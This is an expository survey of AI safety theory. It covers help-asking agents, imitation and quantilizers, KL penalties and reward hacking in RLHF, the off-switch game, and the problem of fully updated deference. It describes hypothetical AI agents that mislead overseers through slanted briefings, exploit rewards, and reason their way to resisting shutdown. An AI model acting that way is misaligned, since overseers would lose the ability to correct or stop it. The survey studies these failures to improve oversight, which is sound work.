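| Numbers needed to describe a situation ($n$) | Exponent | Regret, or questions, over a million steps | Share of all steps | Steps until that share is 1% |
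|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 3/4 | 32,000 | 3% | $10^{8}$ |
| 2 | 5/6 | 100,000 | 10% | $10^{12}$ |
| 5 | 11/12 | 320,000 | 32% | $10^{24}$ |
| 10 | 21/22 | 530,000 | 53% | $10^{44}$ |

These figures ignore constants and a factor in the regret bound that grows with the logarithm of $T$. At a million steps this factor is about 14, and including it pushes every row except the first above a million, the most the agent could possibly lose. The share in the fourth column is also the bound on the total extra chance of catastrophe compared with the mentor, before the same factors. It is 3% for one dimension and 53% for ten. (The first paper's bound on questions was looser, at 100,000 for one dimension and about 720,000 for ten.)

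The agent learns slowly because it needs examples from across the whole space of situations. In a run of a million steps in one dimension, the algorithm treats a situation as familiar if it lies within 0.001 of an earlier one, and about a thousand examples can cover a line of length 1 that closely. In ten dimensions it relaxes the distance to about 0.28, which makes mistakes much worse, and it still needs roughly 285,000 examples. A steward's situation would take far more than ten numbers to describe. Plaut and colleagues suggest giving the agent a stock of examples before it starts, which could considerably reduce the number of questions it asks.

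Suppose a steward makes a million decisions a day and the mentor needs one minute to answer each question. Answering the first day's questions would take about 66 people working eight hours each under the one-dimensional figure, and about 1,100 under the ten-dimensional figure.

The two kinds of agent have different strengths:

| | Agent with a list of hypotheses | Agent that asks when a situation is unfamiliar |
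|---|---|---|
| Situations | Finitely many | Unlimited |
| What it needs at the start | A list that contains the truth | The class of possible mentor policies, and a reliable measure of similarity |
| What the mentor must be like | Never enters a trap, sometimes takes the best action | Consistent, and safe enough to be worth matching |
| What the guarantee compares it with | The best policy | The mentor |
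| Handovers over a million steps, ignoring constants | 32 | 32,000 or more |

### Recognising unfamiliar situations in practice

The experiments in Plaut's research agenda, *AI Safety via Generalization and Caution*, use the video game CoinRun, in which an agent has to reach a coin. During training the coin is always at the right-hand end of the level, and by the end of training the agent collects it about 95% of the time. When researchers move the coin elsewhere, the agent runs past it to the right-hand wall. It had learned to go right, and the training levels gave no evidence that this was the wrong goal.

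Plaut and his collaborators let such an agent ask for help, and a mentor then took over for the rest of the level. Two of the simplest rules for when to ask did best. One was to ask when the agent's preferred action had a low probability, and the other was to ask with the same fixed probability at every step. More sophisticated detectors of unfamiliar situations did no better than choosing at random, at the start of each level, whether to ask. Plaut thinks this is probably because a small coin in a new place is a subtler change than these detectors usually have to find.

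He describes the results as moderate success at best. The rule with a fixed probability works partly because an agent that misses the coin stays in the level longer, which gives it more chances to ask. The rule would be of little use if running to the wall did damage. These agents didn't use the algorithm from the theorem, which assumes a perfect measure of similarity. The experiments suggest that this assumption is hard to meet even in a simple game, and Plaut and colleagues say that the algorithm isn't ready for practical use.

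For a steward, similarity also has to reflect what people care about. Suppose two wetlands have the same size, soil and birds, but residents have scattered their relatives' ashes in one of them. The mentor approves a solar farm on the other, and the steward then builds one on the wetland with the ashes, without asking, because it measures no difference between them. Plaut and colleagues give the example of an X-ray on which the risk of cancer jumps when a spot exceeds 3 mm, and say that under a good measure of similarity, spots of 3 mm and 3.1 mm would be very different. But designing such a measure for wetlands requires some of the knowledge of people's values that the steward asks the mentor for.

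### Plans the mentor doesn't understand

Kosoy (2017), in *Delegative Reinforcement Learning with a Merely Sane Advisor*, concedes that her conditions are unrealistic for people. She adds that they make the model unsuitable for an AI meant to prevent catastrophes, because the mentor must already be able to avoid any catastrophe himself.

The problem is worse if the AI is much more intelligent than the mentor. Suppose the steward could remove salt from the aquifer by releasing engineered microbes, and the mentor can't follow the biology. If he always refuses, he never takes the best action, which breaks Kosoy's second condition. The steward assumes that he would have used the microbes at least 10% of the time if they were best, so after enough refusals it concludes that they are not. If he sometimes approves plans he doesn't understand, he may approve one that is a trap, which breaks the first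 condition. The steward assumes that he would never release the microbes under any hypothesis on which they are ruinous, so a single mistaken approval reduces the probability of the true hypothesis to zero. If the damage takes twenty years to appear, the steward may have treated every other aquifer in the region by then.

Designers could allow for mistakes by having every hypothesis give the mentor a small chance of approving a ruinous plan. One approval would then be strong but not conclusive evidence that a plan is safe. But the safety check would stop working, because it passes any action the mentor has some chance of taking, and that would now include ruinous ones. The agent would need to weigh expected losses instead, as in *Delegative Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, which requires the mentor's chance of choosing a trap to be extremely small.

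The guarantee in *Safe Learning Under Irreversible Dynamics via Asking for Help* holds even if the mentor is fallible, but only because it measures the agent's performance against the mentor's. If the mentor would cause a disaster, an agent that does the same has no regret. To have a 99% chance of getting through a million decisions without a catastrophe, a mentor could make a fatal error only about once in every hundred million decisions. Plaut and colleagues think people should perhaps avoid a high-stakes application if no such mentor exists.

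*Delegative Inverse Reinforcement Learning* also considers a mentor who doesn't know how the world works but has beliefs about it. If the agent correctly regards those beliefs as well calibrated, it does about as well as anyone could with only those beliefs. Kosoy argues that designers can't expect more, because no method can guarantee a good result when the same action is a trap in one world and essential in another, and nothing observable distinguishes the worlds beforehand. This limit is reasonable, but it means an AI can miss something important because the person it asks doesn't know about it.

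The mentor also has to act sensibly in every situation where he might take over, including those the AI has created. A person who would never start building a risky dam may not know how to stop construction safely when it is half finished. A preview of each stage, like the one Bostrom considered, would let the mentor object while he still understood the plan.

### Misleading the mentor

In *Delegative Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, some states are corrupt, meaning that the mentor's choices no longer provide useful information. An AI might have sabotaged the channel that transmits his decisions, manipulated him, or replaced him with someone else. The agent learns to avoid these states from a mentor who avoids them. To teach it this, the mentor has to behave as if the agent will act as harmfully as possible once a state is corrupt. Kosoy considers this requirement much too strong. By the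 time a mentor was compromised, a well-informed agent might be able to notice and continue without him.

The mentor can steer away from corruption only if he recognises the steps that lead to it, and manipulation may consist of many steps that each look harmless. A steward that writes the mentor's weekly briefing could leave out a little more each week, and he might approve every briefing. In Plaut and colleagues' model, the mentor has a fixed policy and responds to the real situation. But a mentor who relies on briefings will respond the same way to two different situations if the steward describes them identically. The steward would then learn a policy that reflects its own descriptions.

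This problem can arise without bad intent. If the steward has learned which kinds of plan the mentor approves quickly, and presents its plans in that form to save him time, his approval becomes weaker evidence that they are safe. The mentor's own instruments would help him check the steward's account, but only for things people already know how to measure.

Plaut accepts that a misaligned agent would probably misreport its uncertainty and avoid asking for help. He thinks designers should make asking for help part of an agent's training, so that it is unsure of its true objective and gains by asking. He doesn't intend it as a way to catch an agent that already has bad goals. He responds to the objection that people couldn't answer enough questions by arguing that nobody should deploy agents in high-stakes work without at least partial supervision, though he expects commercial pressure to lead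 some companies to do so anyway. He also thinks an agent should act cautiously until help arrives, perhaps by doing nothing or following a safe fallback policy. Doing nothing can be dangerous when a steward runs a region's pumps, so its designers would have to choose the fallback before any question went unanswered.

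## Imitating people as a fallback

One possible fallback is to do whatever the mentor would have done. If the river is rising and nobody answers the steward's question, the steward can predict which gates an experienced engineer would open, and open those. It doesn't need a reward function for this, because the engineer's habits already reflect much of what people care about, including things nobody has written down. (Developers use a looser version of this rule when they tell today's AI agents to follow professional custom.) But the prediction may be wrong, and people will want a superintelligence to do better than the engineer.

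### Copying a person and asking when unsure

Most theory of imitation, like most theory of trial and error, assumes that the world restarts after each attempt. *Fully General Online Imitation Learning* (Cohen, Hutter and Nanda, 2021) presents an imitator for a world that never restarts. Like Cohen and Hutter's pessimistic agent, it ranks models by probability and ignores the least likely, but its models are of the demonstrator, the person it copies. It keeps every model whose probability is at least a fixed fraction α of the combined probability of that model and all more likely ones.

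For each action, the imitator takes the lowest probability that any of these models gives it, and takes the action by itself with only that probability. These lowest figures usually add up to less than 1. With the probability left over, the imitator asks the demonstrator to choose. Suppose the steward has kept three models of the engineer:

| | Open the gate fully | Open it halfway | Leave it shut |
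|---|---|---|---|
| Model 1 | 60% | 30% | 10% |
| Model 2 | 50% | 50% | 0% |
| Model 3 | 70% | 20% | 10% |
| Steward acts alone | 50% | 20% | 0% |

The steward asks the engineer the remaining 30% of the time. It never leaves the gate shut on its own, because one model predicts that she never would.

If the true model is among those kept, the steward is never more likely to take an action on its own than the engineer would be. Since she also chooses on 30% of occasions, any action is at most 1.3 times as likely as it would be if she always chose. These excesses can compound over many steps, so Cohen and colleagues prove a bound for the whole period. If an event would have been extremely unlikely with the demonstrator in charge throughout, it is also unlikely with the imitator in charge. They also prove that the imitator asks the demonstrator less and less often.

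They tried the method on a simulated travel agency, where the demonstrator recommends restaurants to three fussy clients. A client quits if the recommendations clearly stop matching his tastes. The imitator had about half a million models of the demonstrator. Over 20 runs of 32,768 steps each, it asked for help about 487 times per run, on roughly 4% of the recommendations, and no client ever quit.

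The theorems guarantee much less than this. With the travel agency's settings and every model equally likely at the start, the bound is informative only for events that the demonstrator would cause with probability below about $e^{-6\times 10^{19}}$, which in effect means things she would never do. The proofs also assume that the true demonstrator is on the list, that α is well below her initial probability, and that the world responds to an action in the same way whoever takes it. The last assumption is doubtful for a steward, since residents might accept a letter from the engineer and resent the same letter from a machine.

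### Picking from the better human choices

A perfect imitator is only as good as the person it copies. Jessica Taylor proposed the quantilizer as a compromise between copying people and maximising a score. *New paper* (2015), an announcement from MIRI, where she worked, explains that a quantilizer ranks actions by expected utility and picks at random from the top few percent of some distribution, such as the actions a person might take. Picking from the top 10% makes each action at most ten times as likely as it was in the original distribution. The expected harm, including any the ranking misses, is therefore at most ten times what the person would cause.

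Suppose that one in 10,000 of the water plans local officials might draw up would ruin the wetland, and that the steward's scores don't reflect this. Suppose also that the scores are spread evenly from 0 to 100.

| The steward picks at random from | Average score | Greatest possible chance of ruining the wetland |
|---|---|---|
| All the officials' plans | 50 | 0.01% |
| The best 10% | 95 | 0.1% |
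| The best 1% | 99.5 | 1% |
| The best 0.01% | almost 100 | 100% |

The first step gives most of the gain, while each further step adds little to the score and multiplies the risk. A quantilizer will also rarely evade its limits by building a second machine that maximises the score, as long as people would rarely do this.

*When to use quantilization* points out that the bound assumes the unseen effects of human actions are only harmful. If one plan in a thousand does unseen harm of 1,000 and another one in a thousand does unseen good of 1,000, copying the officials has an average unseen effect of 0. But the best 10% of plans may include all the harmful ones and none of the helpful ones, for an average of −10. If unseen effects can be unlimited in both directions, only pure imitation has any guarantee. The post considers this the right assumption for a fully general, autonomous task, which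 is the kind a sovereign would have.

MIRI also reports that quantilizers do badly in repeated decisions. Suppose the engineer opens a small gate on half of all days, at random, and the steward's scores slightly favour opening it. A steward that picks from the better half of her choices each day will open it every day. On any single day, the steward is at most twice as likely as she is to make a given choice. But if a hundred openings in a row would drain the wetland, the steward is certain to drain it, while the engineer's chance of doing so is about one in $10^{30}$. *Quantilal control for finite MDPs* gives an efficient method for long series of decisions, but it assumes that the harms at different times are independent, which isn't true of the gate.

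The steward can restore the guarantee by quantilizing its whole plan at once, but it then gains only about as much over the entire period as someone who drew up ten complete plans and kept the best. Quantilizing also requires a range of likely human choices to select from. If the steward can predict the engineer almost perfectly, selecting from the best 10% of her likely choices gives the same result as copying her.

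### Seeking reward while staying close to people

The main practical use of imitation as a safeguard is in language models. Developers first train them to predict text that people have written, so they begin as imitators. Developers then use reinforcement learning to raise a reward, and usually subtract a penalty for moving away from the imitator. The penalty is based on the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence between the new policy $\pi$ and the imitator $\pi_0$:

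$$\text{KL}(\pi\,\|\,\pi_0) = \sum_x \pi(x)\,\log\frac{\pi(x)}{\pi_0(x)}$$

This measures how much evidence an observer would expect to get against $\pi$ being the imitator by watching it act. The unit is nats if the logarithm is natural.

*RL with KL penalties is better viewed as Bayesian inference* (2022) shows that the best policy under a KL penalty for departing from the imitator is the imitator's distribution with each output $x$ reweighted by $\exp(r(x)/\beta)$, where $r$ is the reward and $\beta$ the strength of the penalty. A quantilizer limits how many times likelier any action can become, but this formula sets no limit unless the reward is bounded. If an output has a one in a million chance under the imitator and its reward exceeds that of all the others by $20\beta$, the best policy produces it more than 99% of the time. *GARDO* (2025), a study of image generators, adds that when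 two outputs are equally likely under the imitator, their relative probability under the best policy depends only on the reward, even if the reward is wrong.

*RL, but don't do anything I wouldn't do* (Cohen, Bengio and colleagues, 2024) identifies a deeper problem, which is that the imitator only approximates the people it copies. Suppose an engineer would never drain the wetland, but an imitator trained on limited data gives this a probability of 0.1%. An agent that matches the imitator exactly will drain the wetland 0.1% of the time. Its KL divergence from the imitator is zero, but its divergence from the engineer is infinite.

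They prove that this gap can allow almost any behaviour, using a doctored copy of some model of the engineer, like the copies that make Cohen and Hutter's pessimistic agent cautious. The copy matches the original model until something unprecedented happens, such as the first flood in August, and then does whatever maximises the agent's reward. If describing the copy takes 20 more bits than describing the original, an ideal Bayesian imitator must keep giving the copy about a millionth of the original's probability until the flood comes. The agent can therefore wait for the flood and switch to maximising reward for a one-time penalty of about 20 bits, or 14 nats. More data on the engineer raises this penalty only by making simple unprecedented events rarer, which happens extraordinarily slowly.

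The proof concerns an ideal predictor that nobody can build, so Cohen and colleagues also ran an experiment with Mixtral, a language model. An agent played a teacher in a written conversation, and a second program rewarded it for positive sentiment in the student's replies. The experiment limited the agent's total KL divergence from the original Mixtral to 10 nats per conversation in some runs and 20 in others. The agent learned to say nothing, because an empty reply from the student counted as neutral and received half the maximum reward. Once the teacher had been silent a few times, the original Mixtral also predicted more silence. The agent therefore used most of its allowed divergence on the first few empty messages and could then stay silent while adding almost none.

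A budget of 10 nats roughly allows behaviour that the imitator would produce once in 22,000 conversations. The researchers doubted that even one real teacher in 22,000 would keep silent like this. A language model that compared transcripts preferred the original Mixtral to the 20-nat agent 89% of the time. Spreading the same total budget over a longer conversation didn't weaken the effect, so a low average per word gives little reassurance. The agent's silence was impolite rather than catastrophic, and the result doesn't confirm the whole theory, but it does show an agent turning a small budget into a lasting change.

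To fix this, they propose measuring the agent's distance from the cautious imitator of 2021. That imitator never assigns an action a higher probability than the demonstrator does, so an agent that stays within 10 nats of the imitator also stays within 10 nats of the demonstrator. But no one yet knows how to approximate this imitator well, and the agent would sometimes have to stop and ask for help.

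Later experiments suggest that staying close to the starting policy helps mostly by protecting against a bad reward. In *Learning a Pessimistic Reward Model in RLHF* (2025), a language model trained on an ordinary learned reward did much better with a penalty for moving away from that policy than without one. When the reward model was trained to avoid overestimates, the penalty became unnecessary, and the language model reached good policies far from the starting one. This supports improving the reward as well as limiting the distance.

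The right strength for the penalty is also hard to find. *Repairing Reward Functions with Feedback to Mitigate Reward Hacking* (2025) explains that a strict penalty keeps the agent from doing much better than its reference policy, while a loose one lets it exploit the reward again. *Modification-Considering Value Learning for Reward Hacking Mitigation in RL* (2026) tested this on simulated control tasks and found that often no single strength both prevented the exploitation and allowed real improvement. *Verifier Errors in RLVR* (2026) points out that staying close to the reference policy limits how much the rate of cheating can change, so the rate stays low only if the reference policy rarely cheats.

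Some developers periodically reset the reference to the current policy, which resembles the daily decisions about the gate. Each stage stays close to the one before but multiplies an output's weight by $\exp(r/\beta)$, so $k$ stages amount to one stage with a penalty $k$ times weaker. *Gradient Regularization Mitigates Reward Hacking in Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2026) confirmed this pattern for the learned reward but found significantly higher true quality with resets, which the researchers attribute to the path that training takes. So the formula for the final policy doesn't fully predict the result of a real training run.

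Another way to use imperfect imitators is to compare several. *Consensus Sampling for Safer Generative AI* (2025) draws an output from a group of models and tends to reject it if only a few of them would have produced it. If three of five models are assumed to be safe, the method accepts an output with a probability equal to the average of the three lowest probabilities the models give it, divided by the average of all five. It always rejects an output that only one or two of the models could produce. If no output passes within a set number of tries, the system abstains. *Towards Provably Secure Generative AI* (2025) notes that the method relies on safe models outnumbering unsafe ones. However, models that learned from the same human text may well share the same faults.

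### Doing what people would approve of

Paul Christiano's approval-directed agent is similar to an imitator. In *Abstract approval-direction*, the agent picks the action that its human operator would consider best upon reflection. Unlike an imitator, it can take actions she would never have thought of, as long as she would recognise them as good. It judges each action by her opinion of that action, so nobody has to write down a goal for the whole future.

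Mistakes in this design may do less damage than mistakes in a goal. If the operator rates actions lazily, the agent will probably work lazily rather than skillfully pursue the wrong goal. But if she predictably rates some harmful plans highly, an agent looking for the highest rating will find them. Her ratings must also reflect how much is at stake. If she always rates the best action 1 and every other action 0, an agent that is 99% sure that pumping hard is best will do it, even if it would ruin the aquifer in the other 1% of cases.

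*MONA* (2025) adapts approval to reinforcement learning. The agent optimises only one step at a time, and an overseer adds a reward for how much she thinks each step improves future prospects. Suppose a steward could dredge a harmless-looking channel this year to make draining the wetland easy in three years. Ordinary reinforcement learning would credit the dredging with some of the later reward. Under MONA, the dredging gets only its immediate reward and the overseer's, so the steward has no reason to learn a long strategy that she can't follow. It could still exploit mistakes in her judgement of single steps, which the researchers consider an easier problem. However, the overseer has to supply all the foresight, and a long plan that she doesn't understand gets no credit even if it is good.

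### Human limits at superhuman speed

Imitation preserves people's mistakes along with their values, and a fast steward would make even rare mistakes often. If one engineer in ten makes an irreversible mistake in a career of a million decisions, a steward that copied such engineers perfectly and made a million decisions a day would make one about every ten days. Ten thousand engineers making 100 decisions a day each would make as many, but their mistakes would differ and they could catch each other's, whereas ten thousand copies of one engineer would share her blind spots.

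A superintelligence would also face choices for which there is no human example. If it could redirect every river on a continent, it would learn little about whether to do so from a record of how engineers open gates. The cautious imitator would rely on its mentor's answer, but the mentor may not understand the plan. An ordinary imitator would have to guess what a person would do. Even a good guess might not be reassuring, because the closest precedents are rulers with few checks on their power, and many of them used it badly.

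The safest forms of imitation give up much of what people would want from a superintelligence. *When to use quantilization* concludes that pure imitation can produce a mind that thinks faster than people but not better. Cohen and colleagues expect their remedy to allow somewhat superhuman performance without catastrophe, but say they have no plan for reaching the highest level.

Imitation works best as a fallback for routine decisions with a long human record, such as which gates to open overnight. It is much weaker on the choice the steward most needs help with. Because planners in many countries drained wetlands for centuries, an accurate copy of a typical planner might well build the solar farm. The designers could have the steward copy only people who think carefully about permanent losses, but choosing those people requires a judgement about values.

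## How long uncertainty keeps an agent deferring to people

When a choice has no good human precedent, the steward can propose a plan and let people stop it, but this protects them only if the steward accepts their answer. A machine much more capable than its designers might get around any restriction, so it would be safer if the steward had its own reason to let people overrule it. Uncertainty about what people value can give it that reason.

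### The off-switch game

*The Off-Switch Game* (Hadfield-Menell, Dragan and colleagues, 2016) models this situation with one robot and one person. The robot can take an action without asking, switch itself off, or propose the action and wait for the person to allow it or switch the robot off. The robot aims to do what is best for the person but is uncertain how much the action is worth to her. Switching off is worth 0.

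*Off-Switching Not Guaranteed* (Neth, 2025) illustrates the game with an example from Stuart Russell, one of the game's designers. Rob, an AI assistant, could book an expensive hotel for Alice, and thinks its value to her is equally likely to be anything from −40 to 60. Booking without asking is worth 10 on average. If Rob asks, there is a 60% chance that Alice approves, in which case the hotel is worth 30 on average. If she refuses, the result is 0. Asking is worth 0.6 × 30 = 18. This is 8 more than booking without asking, because Alice prevents an expected loss of 0.4 × 20 = 8 by refusing when she would dislike the hotel.

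Hadfield-Menell and colleagues prove that if the person always chooses what is best for her, the robot never does worse by deferring, and does strictly better if it thinks its action could turn out either good or bad for her. They compare this to Good's theorem because her decision gives the robot free information.

The robot has a reason to wait for her decision only if it treats that decision as evidence about what she values. If it thought she pressed the switch at random, waiting would only give it some chance of an outcome it could already choose for itself.

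### Mistakes and confidence

People don't always choose what is best for them. Suppose Alice gives the wrong answer with probability $\varepsilon$, whether or not she would like the hotel. Let $G$ be the expected benefit of booking, counting only the cases in which she would like it, and $L$ the expected harm, counting only the cases in which she wouldn't. Booking without asking is worth $G - L$, and asking is worth $(1-\varepsilon)G - \varepsilon L$. Asking is better when

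$$\varepsilon < \frac{L}{G+L}$$

In the first example $G$ is 18 and $L$ is 8, so Rob should ask if Alice errs less than about 31% of the time. As he becomes more confident that she would like the hotel, $L$ shrinks and he tolerates fewer errors:

| Rob's range for the hotel's value | Booking without asking | Asking, if Alice never errs | Error rate above which Rob stops asking |
|---|---|---|---|
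| −40 to 60 | 10 | 18 | 31% |
| −20 to 80 | 30 | 32 | 5.9% |
| −10 to 90 | 40 | 40.5 | 1.2% |
| −1 to 99 | 49 | 49.005 | 0.01% |

For the wetland steward, $G$ is 60 and $L$ is 48, so it should let the residents decide if they are wrong less than 44.4% of the time. This is equivalent to the earlier requirement that a survey be more than 55.6% accurate.

The formula also shows how long deference lasts. Suppose the steward could hold a vote on the solar farm but thinks there is a 10% chance that the vote would misrepresent what residents want. After two consecutive surveys, each 80% accurate, favour hypothesis A (people mainly want cheap power), the steward gives A a 96% probability. It now considers a mistaken veto a greater risk than a mistaken plan, so it builds without a vote. If the vote had only a 1% chance of being wrong, the steward would stop deferring after four such surveys, and at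 0.01% it would stop after seven. It would keep deferring indefinitely only if the vote could never be wrong. These results assume that errors in the surveys and the vote are independent.

Hadfield-Menell and colleagues also considered a person who errs mostly when little is at stake. If the robot's belief about the action's value is a normal distribution with mean $\mu$ and variance $\sigma^2$, the advantage of deferring is

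$$\Delta = \sigma^2\,\mathbb{E}[\pi'(U)] - |\mu|\,\Pr(C)$$

Here $\pi(U)$ is the probability that she allows an action worth $U$, $\pi'$ is how steeply that probability rises with $U$, and $C$ is the event that she overrides the robot's best guess. The first term is what the robot gains because her decisions depend on the action's value. The second is what it would lose if she overrode it at random. If the robot's belief about $U$ has a mean of 10 and the person never errs, the advantage of deferring is 7.6 when the standard deviation is 30, but only about 0.04 when it is 5.

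Sometimes a robot is right not to defer. A self-driving car taking a toddler to preschool alone shouldn't let him switch it off, because its judgment is better than his. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues found that making a robot more uncertain than its evidence warrants strengthens its incentive to defer but makes it less useful. They also found that this loss grows with the number of actions the robot can choose from, which would be very large for a steward.

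Wängberg, Böörs and colleagues (2017), in *A Game-Theoretic Analysis of The Off-Switch Game*, let the robot hold any belief about the action's value and let the person err at different rates on good and bad actions. The robot's best choice then depends on five numbers: the probability that the action is good, its average value if it is good and if it is bad, and the chance that the person judges correctly in each case. The robot should ask rather than act if the expected harm the person would correctly stop exceeds the expected benefit she would wrongly block.

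For example, suppose Alice never approves a hotel she would dislike but refuses a quarter of those she would like, because she hates spending money. In the first row of the table, she would stop harm worth 8 and block benefit worth 4.5, so Rob asks. In the third row, she would stop harm worth 0.5 and block benefit worth about 10, so he books. Rob would gain nothing by asking someone who approves everything, because she would stop no harm.

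Benavoli, Facchini and Zaffalon (2025), in *Why AI Safety Requires Uncertainty, Incomplete Preferences, and Non-Archimedean Utilities*, object that the 2017 model represents an irrational person as someone who minimises her own utility, and that its robot never learns her preferences. In their version, the robot first learns from preferences she reveals about related choices. They prove that when her judgement is imperfect, the robot will stay under her supervision only if it tracks its uncertainty about her utility instead of relying on a single best estimate.

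They also show that people can look irrational because of how someone asks the question. A resident who can't rank the reed beds against the hay meadows, but has to pick one, may pick differently next time. A steward that mistook this for an error would trust her judgement less and defer to her less often.

### Listening without deferring

Neth gives two reasons why an uncertain agent might still not defer. One is that it might not want to learn. Good's theorem assumes that the agent maximises expected utility, as well as trusting its later self. An agent that gives extra weight to bad outcomes, as in Buchak's theory, or that works with a range of probabilities, may refuse free information because it might mislead. So some rules that make the steward more cautious about acting could also make it less willing to ask. Correct updating is also intractable in general, and an agent that knows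 it may update wrongly can have good reason to avoid evidence.

The other reason is that people's answers can mislead. Alice may misspeak, lie, or deceive herself about what she wants. In the third row of the table, Rob does better by booking without asking if this happens more than about 1.2% of the time. At 2%, asking and then obeying is worth about 39.7, while asking and then deciding for himself is worth 40, because he would book whatever she said. Rob therefore loses nothing by listening to Alice, as Good's theorem implies, but he does lose by obeying her, because he can no longer ignore her answer.

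Neth accepts that Rob should overrule Alice if a reasonable prior gives him good reason to be so confident. But designers made Rob uncertain so that they wouldn't have to specify human values correctly, and specifying the right prior is presumably just as hard. Neth also uses an example from Russell, a plan that would stop climate change but turn the sky orange forever. An AI that was fairly sure people wouldn't mind, and that allowed for some misleading answers, might go ahead without asking. Even if such cases were rare, a single one could be irreversible.

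*The Oversight Game* (2025) cites a version of the off-switch game by Garber and colleagues in which private information can lead even an aligned agent to resist shutdown. For instance, if the steward sees that a dam is about to fail and has no time to explain, it has a reason to stop people from switching off the pumps.

### The problem of fully updated deference

Hadfield-Menell and colleagues noted that in their game the person's decision is the only source of information about what she values. If the robot had other sources, it might disable its off switch, learn what it needs, and then decide for itself. Eliezer Yudkowsky, a co-founder of MIRI, called this general difficulty the problem of fully updated deference.

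Arbital's *Problem of fully updated deference* uses a list of policies to explain how long uncertainty keeps an agent deferring to people. Suppose a steward thinks residents want a tract of land for solar panels, hay or birds, with a probability of one third each, and no single use would satisfy more than one of these wishes well. The steward comes to favour solar panels and starts building, and the residents move to shut the steward down. It believes the residents know what they want, so it concludes that solar panels were wrong and that hay and birds are 50% likely each. Suppose also that the steward can achieve a value of 100 by pursuing the right goal, while the residents would achieve 60 without the steward.

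| Policy | If they want hay | If they want birds | Average |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1. Continue with solar panels | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 2. Switch to hay | 100 | 0 | 50 |
| 3. Switch to birds | 0 | 100 | 50 |
| 4. Find the best compromise | 55 | 55 | 55 |
| 5. Shut down and leave the land to the residents | 60 | 60 | 60 |
| 6. Avoid shutdown, learn which is right, then pursue it | 95 | 95 | 95 |

If only the first five policies were available, the steward would let the residents shut it down, even though they are less capable than it is, because they know which goal is right. Designers hoped uncertainty would produce this behaviour. Even here, it depends on the goals being hard to combine. If a compromise were worth 70 under both goals, the steward would choose that instead.

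The sixth policy removes the steward's reason to shut down. It scores 95 in the table because learning takes some time. Even if the steward expected to find the right answer only two times in three, the policy would score about 63 and the steward would still refuse to shut down. It can resist before it has finished learning because it already expects to be able to learn later.

One attempted fix is to make the agent believe that it can't learn the right goal by observation. But the agent defers only if it thinks people's behaviour fits the right goal, and then it can learn the goal by watching them. People might instead behave the same way whichever goal was right, and still do fairly well on all the possible goals. In that case, Arbital argues, the agent could probably find a course of action that does even better on all of them.

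Uncertainty that no observation can resolve doesn't keep an agent deferring to people. An agent that expects to learn nothing more maximises the average of its possible utility functions, so it behaves as if it had one fixed goal. The assistant in the delayed specification game does this when nobody is likely to reveal the goal. A value learner may therefore stop deferring even if it never becomes certain, which earlier results on identifiability imply can happen.

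Suppose the steward gives A a 60% probability and knows that nothing will ever change this. Building the solar farm is worth 12 on average, so the steward builds it. If people's decision doesn't depend on whether A is true, and they would allow the farm with probability $p$, deferring is worth only $12p$. The steward is still uncertain, but it has no reason to ask, and it loses an average of 12 if somebody stops it. An agent keeps deferring because people's decisions might give it information that it can't get more easily in another way.

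### Whether a well-informed agent should defer

Some defenders of value uncertainty reply that the steward may be right to refuse. If its prior gave some probability to people's true values, and it learned correctly, it would eventually know those values and could serve people better than they could serve themselves. Shutting it down would then be a loss by people's own standards. The steward would be aligned with people but not corrigible, because it would not let them correct or stop it. On this view, the problem should shrink as AI improves, because a more capable agent makes fewer mistakes. Arbital accepts part of this, saying that if designers knew how to write a prior that reliably led to true human values, they could tell the AI to improve itself as fast as it liked.

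Paul Christiano thinks the problem of fully updated deference is a good argument for a narrower conclusion, that uncertainty about values can't keep an AI open to correction in the long run. Many researchers doubt that anyone can write such a prior, so they want an AI that accepts correction even if its prior is wrong. Greater intelligence wouldn't fix a wrong prior, because the prior helps determine what the agent regards as a mistake.

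For example, suppose the steward considers that residents might want solar panels, hay or birds, but not that they might want to decide for themselves. When they protest against one plan, it concludes that they would prefer another. It could become certain that they want birds and keep overruling them, even though they are protesting because it overrules them.

According to Christiano, Russell hopes that cognitive science can keep up with AI, so that the best available prior is always good enough. Christiano finds this mostly plausible for a short period. He also thinks an AI might learn the narrower fact that people want to be able to correct it, without first learning everything they value. A steward that had learned this would still accept correction even after it had nothing more to learn about hay and birds.

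Both sides therefore agree that a good enough prior would eventually make deference unnecessary, but they disagree about whether anyone can write one. An agent's early behaviour may not settle this, because while it is still learning from people, an agent with a bad prior could defer as readily as one with a good prior.

Arbital suggests looking for an agent that can believe its own reasoning about values will go wrong, however much evidence it takes into account. Such an agent would treat people's attempt to shut it down as a sign that they would do better without it. An ordinary agent would instead add this sign to its evidence and trust its new conclusion. Arbital compares the belief such an agent needs to Death in Damascus, a puzzle in which a reliable predictor tells someone that Death will be waiting in whichever of two cities he chooses. Some decision theories can represent this situation,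 but nobody has turned them into a design for an AI that accepts shutdown.

### Recent proposals

Another approach is to give people's instructions priority over everything else. Benavoli and colleagues show why an ordinary penalty for disobedience isn't enough. If the steward loses 1,000 points for ignoring a shutdown order, it will still ignore the order whenever doing so gains it more than 1,000. They propose a utility function that ranks options first by obedience to shutdown orders, and then ranks equally obedient options by how well they do the task. They prove that this satisfies their requirements for an agent that is both useful and willing to shut down.

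The idea resembles Boyer-Kassem's defence of precaution, in which no ordinary benefit can make up for a fatal outcome, and it has a similar drawback. Taken literally, it would have the steward give up any benefit for a slightly lower chance of disobeying an order. The idea also needs a reliable account of what counts as an order and who may give one. Benavoli and colleagues acknowledge that this kind of preference is hard to learn from data about people's choices.

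Lazarski and Fernández Fisac (2026), in *Corrigible Assistance in One Round*, keep uncertainty about the goal but change how the robot interprets people. In their example, a person and a robot have stacked two blocks, and each will place one more. The person wants either a wide shape, which needs both blocks beside the stack, or a tall one, which needs one on top and one beside it. An ordinary learner assumes that she acts as if she were working alone. Someone who wants the wide shape would always place her block beside the stack, while someone who wants the tall shape would do so half the time. If the robot first gives the wide shape a probability of $b$, seeing her place a block beside the stack raises this to

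$$\frac{2b}{1+b}$$

With $b$ at 20%, the new probability is only 33%, so the robot puts its block on top and completes the tall shape. If she puts her block on top, the robot puts its own beside the stack, which also produces the tall shape. Whenever $b$ is below one third, she can't get the wide shape no matter what she does, and acting more rationally wouldn't help.

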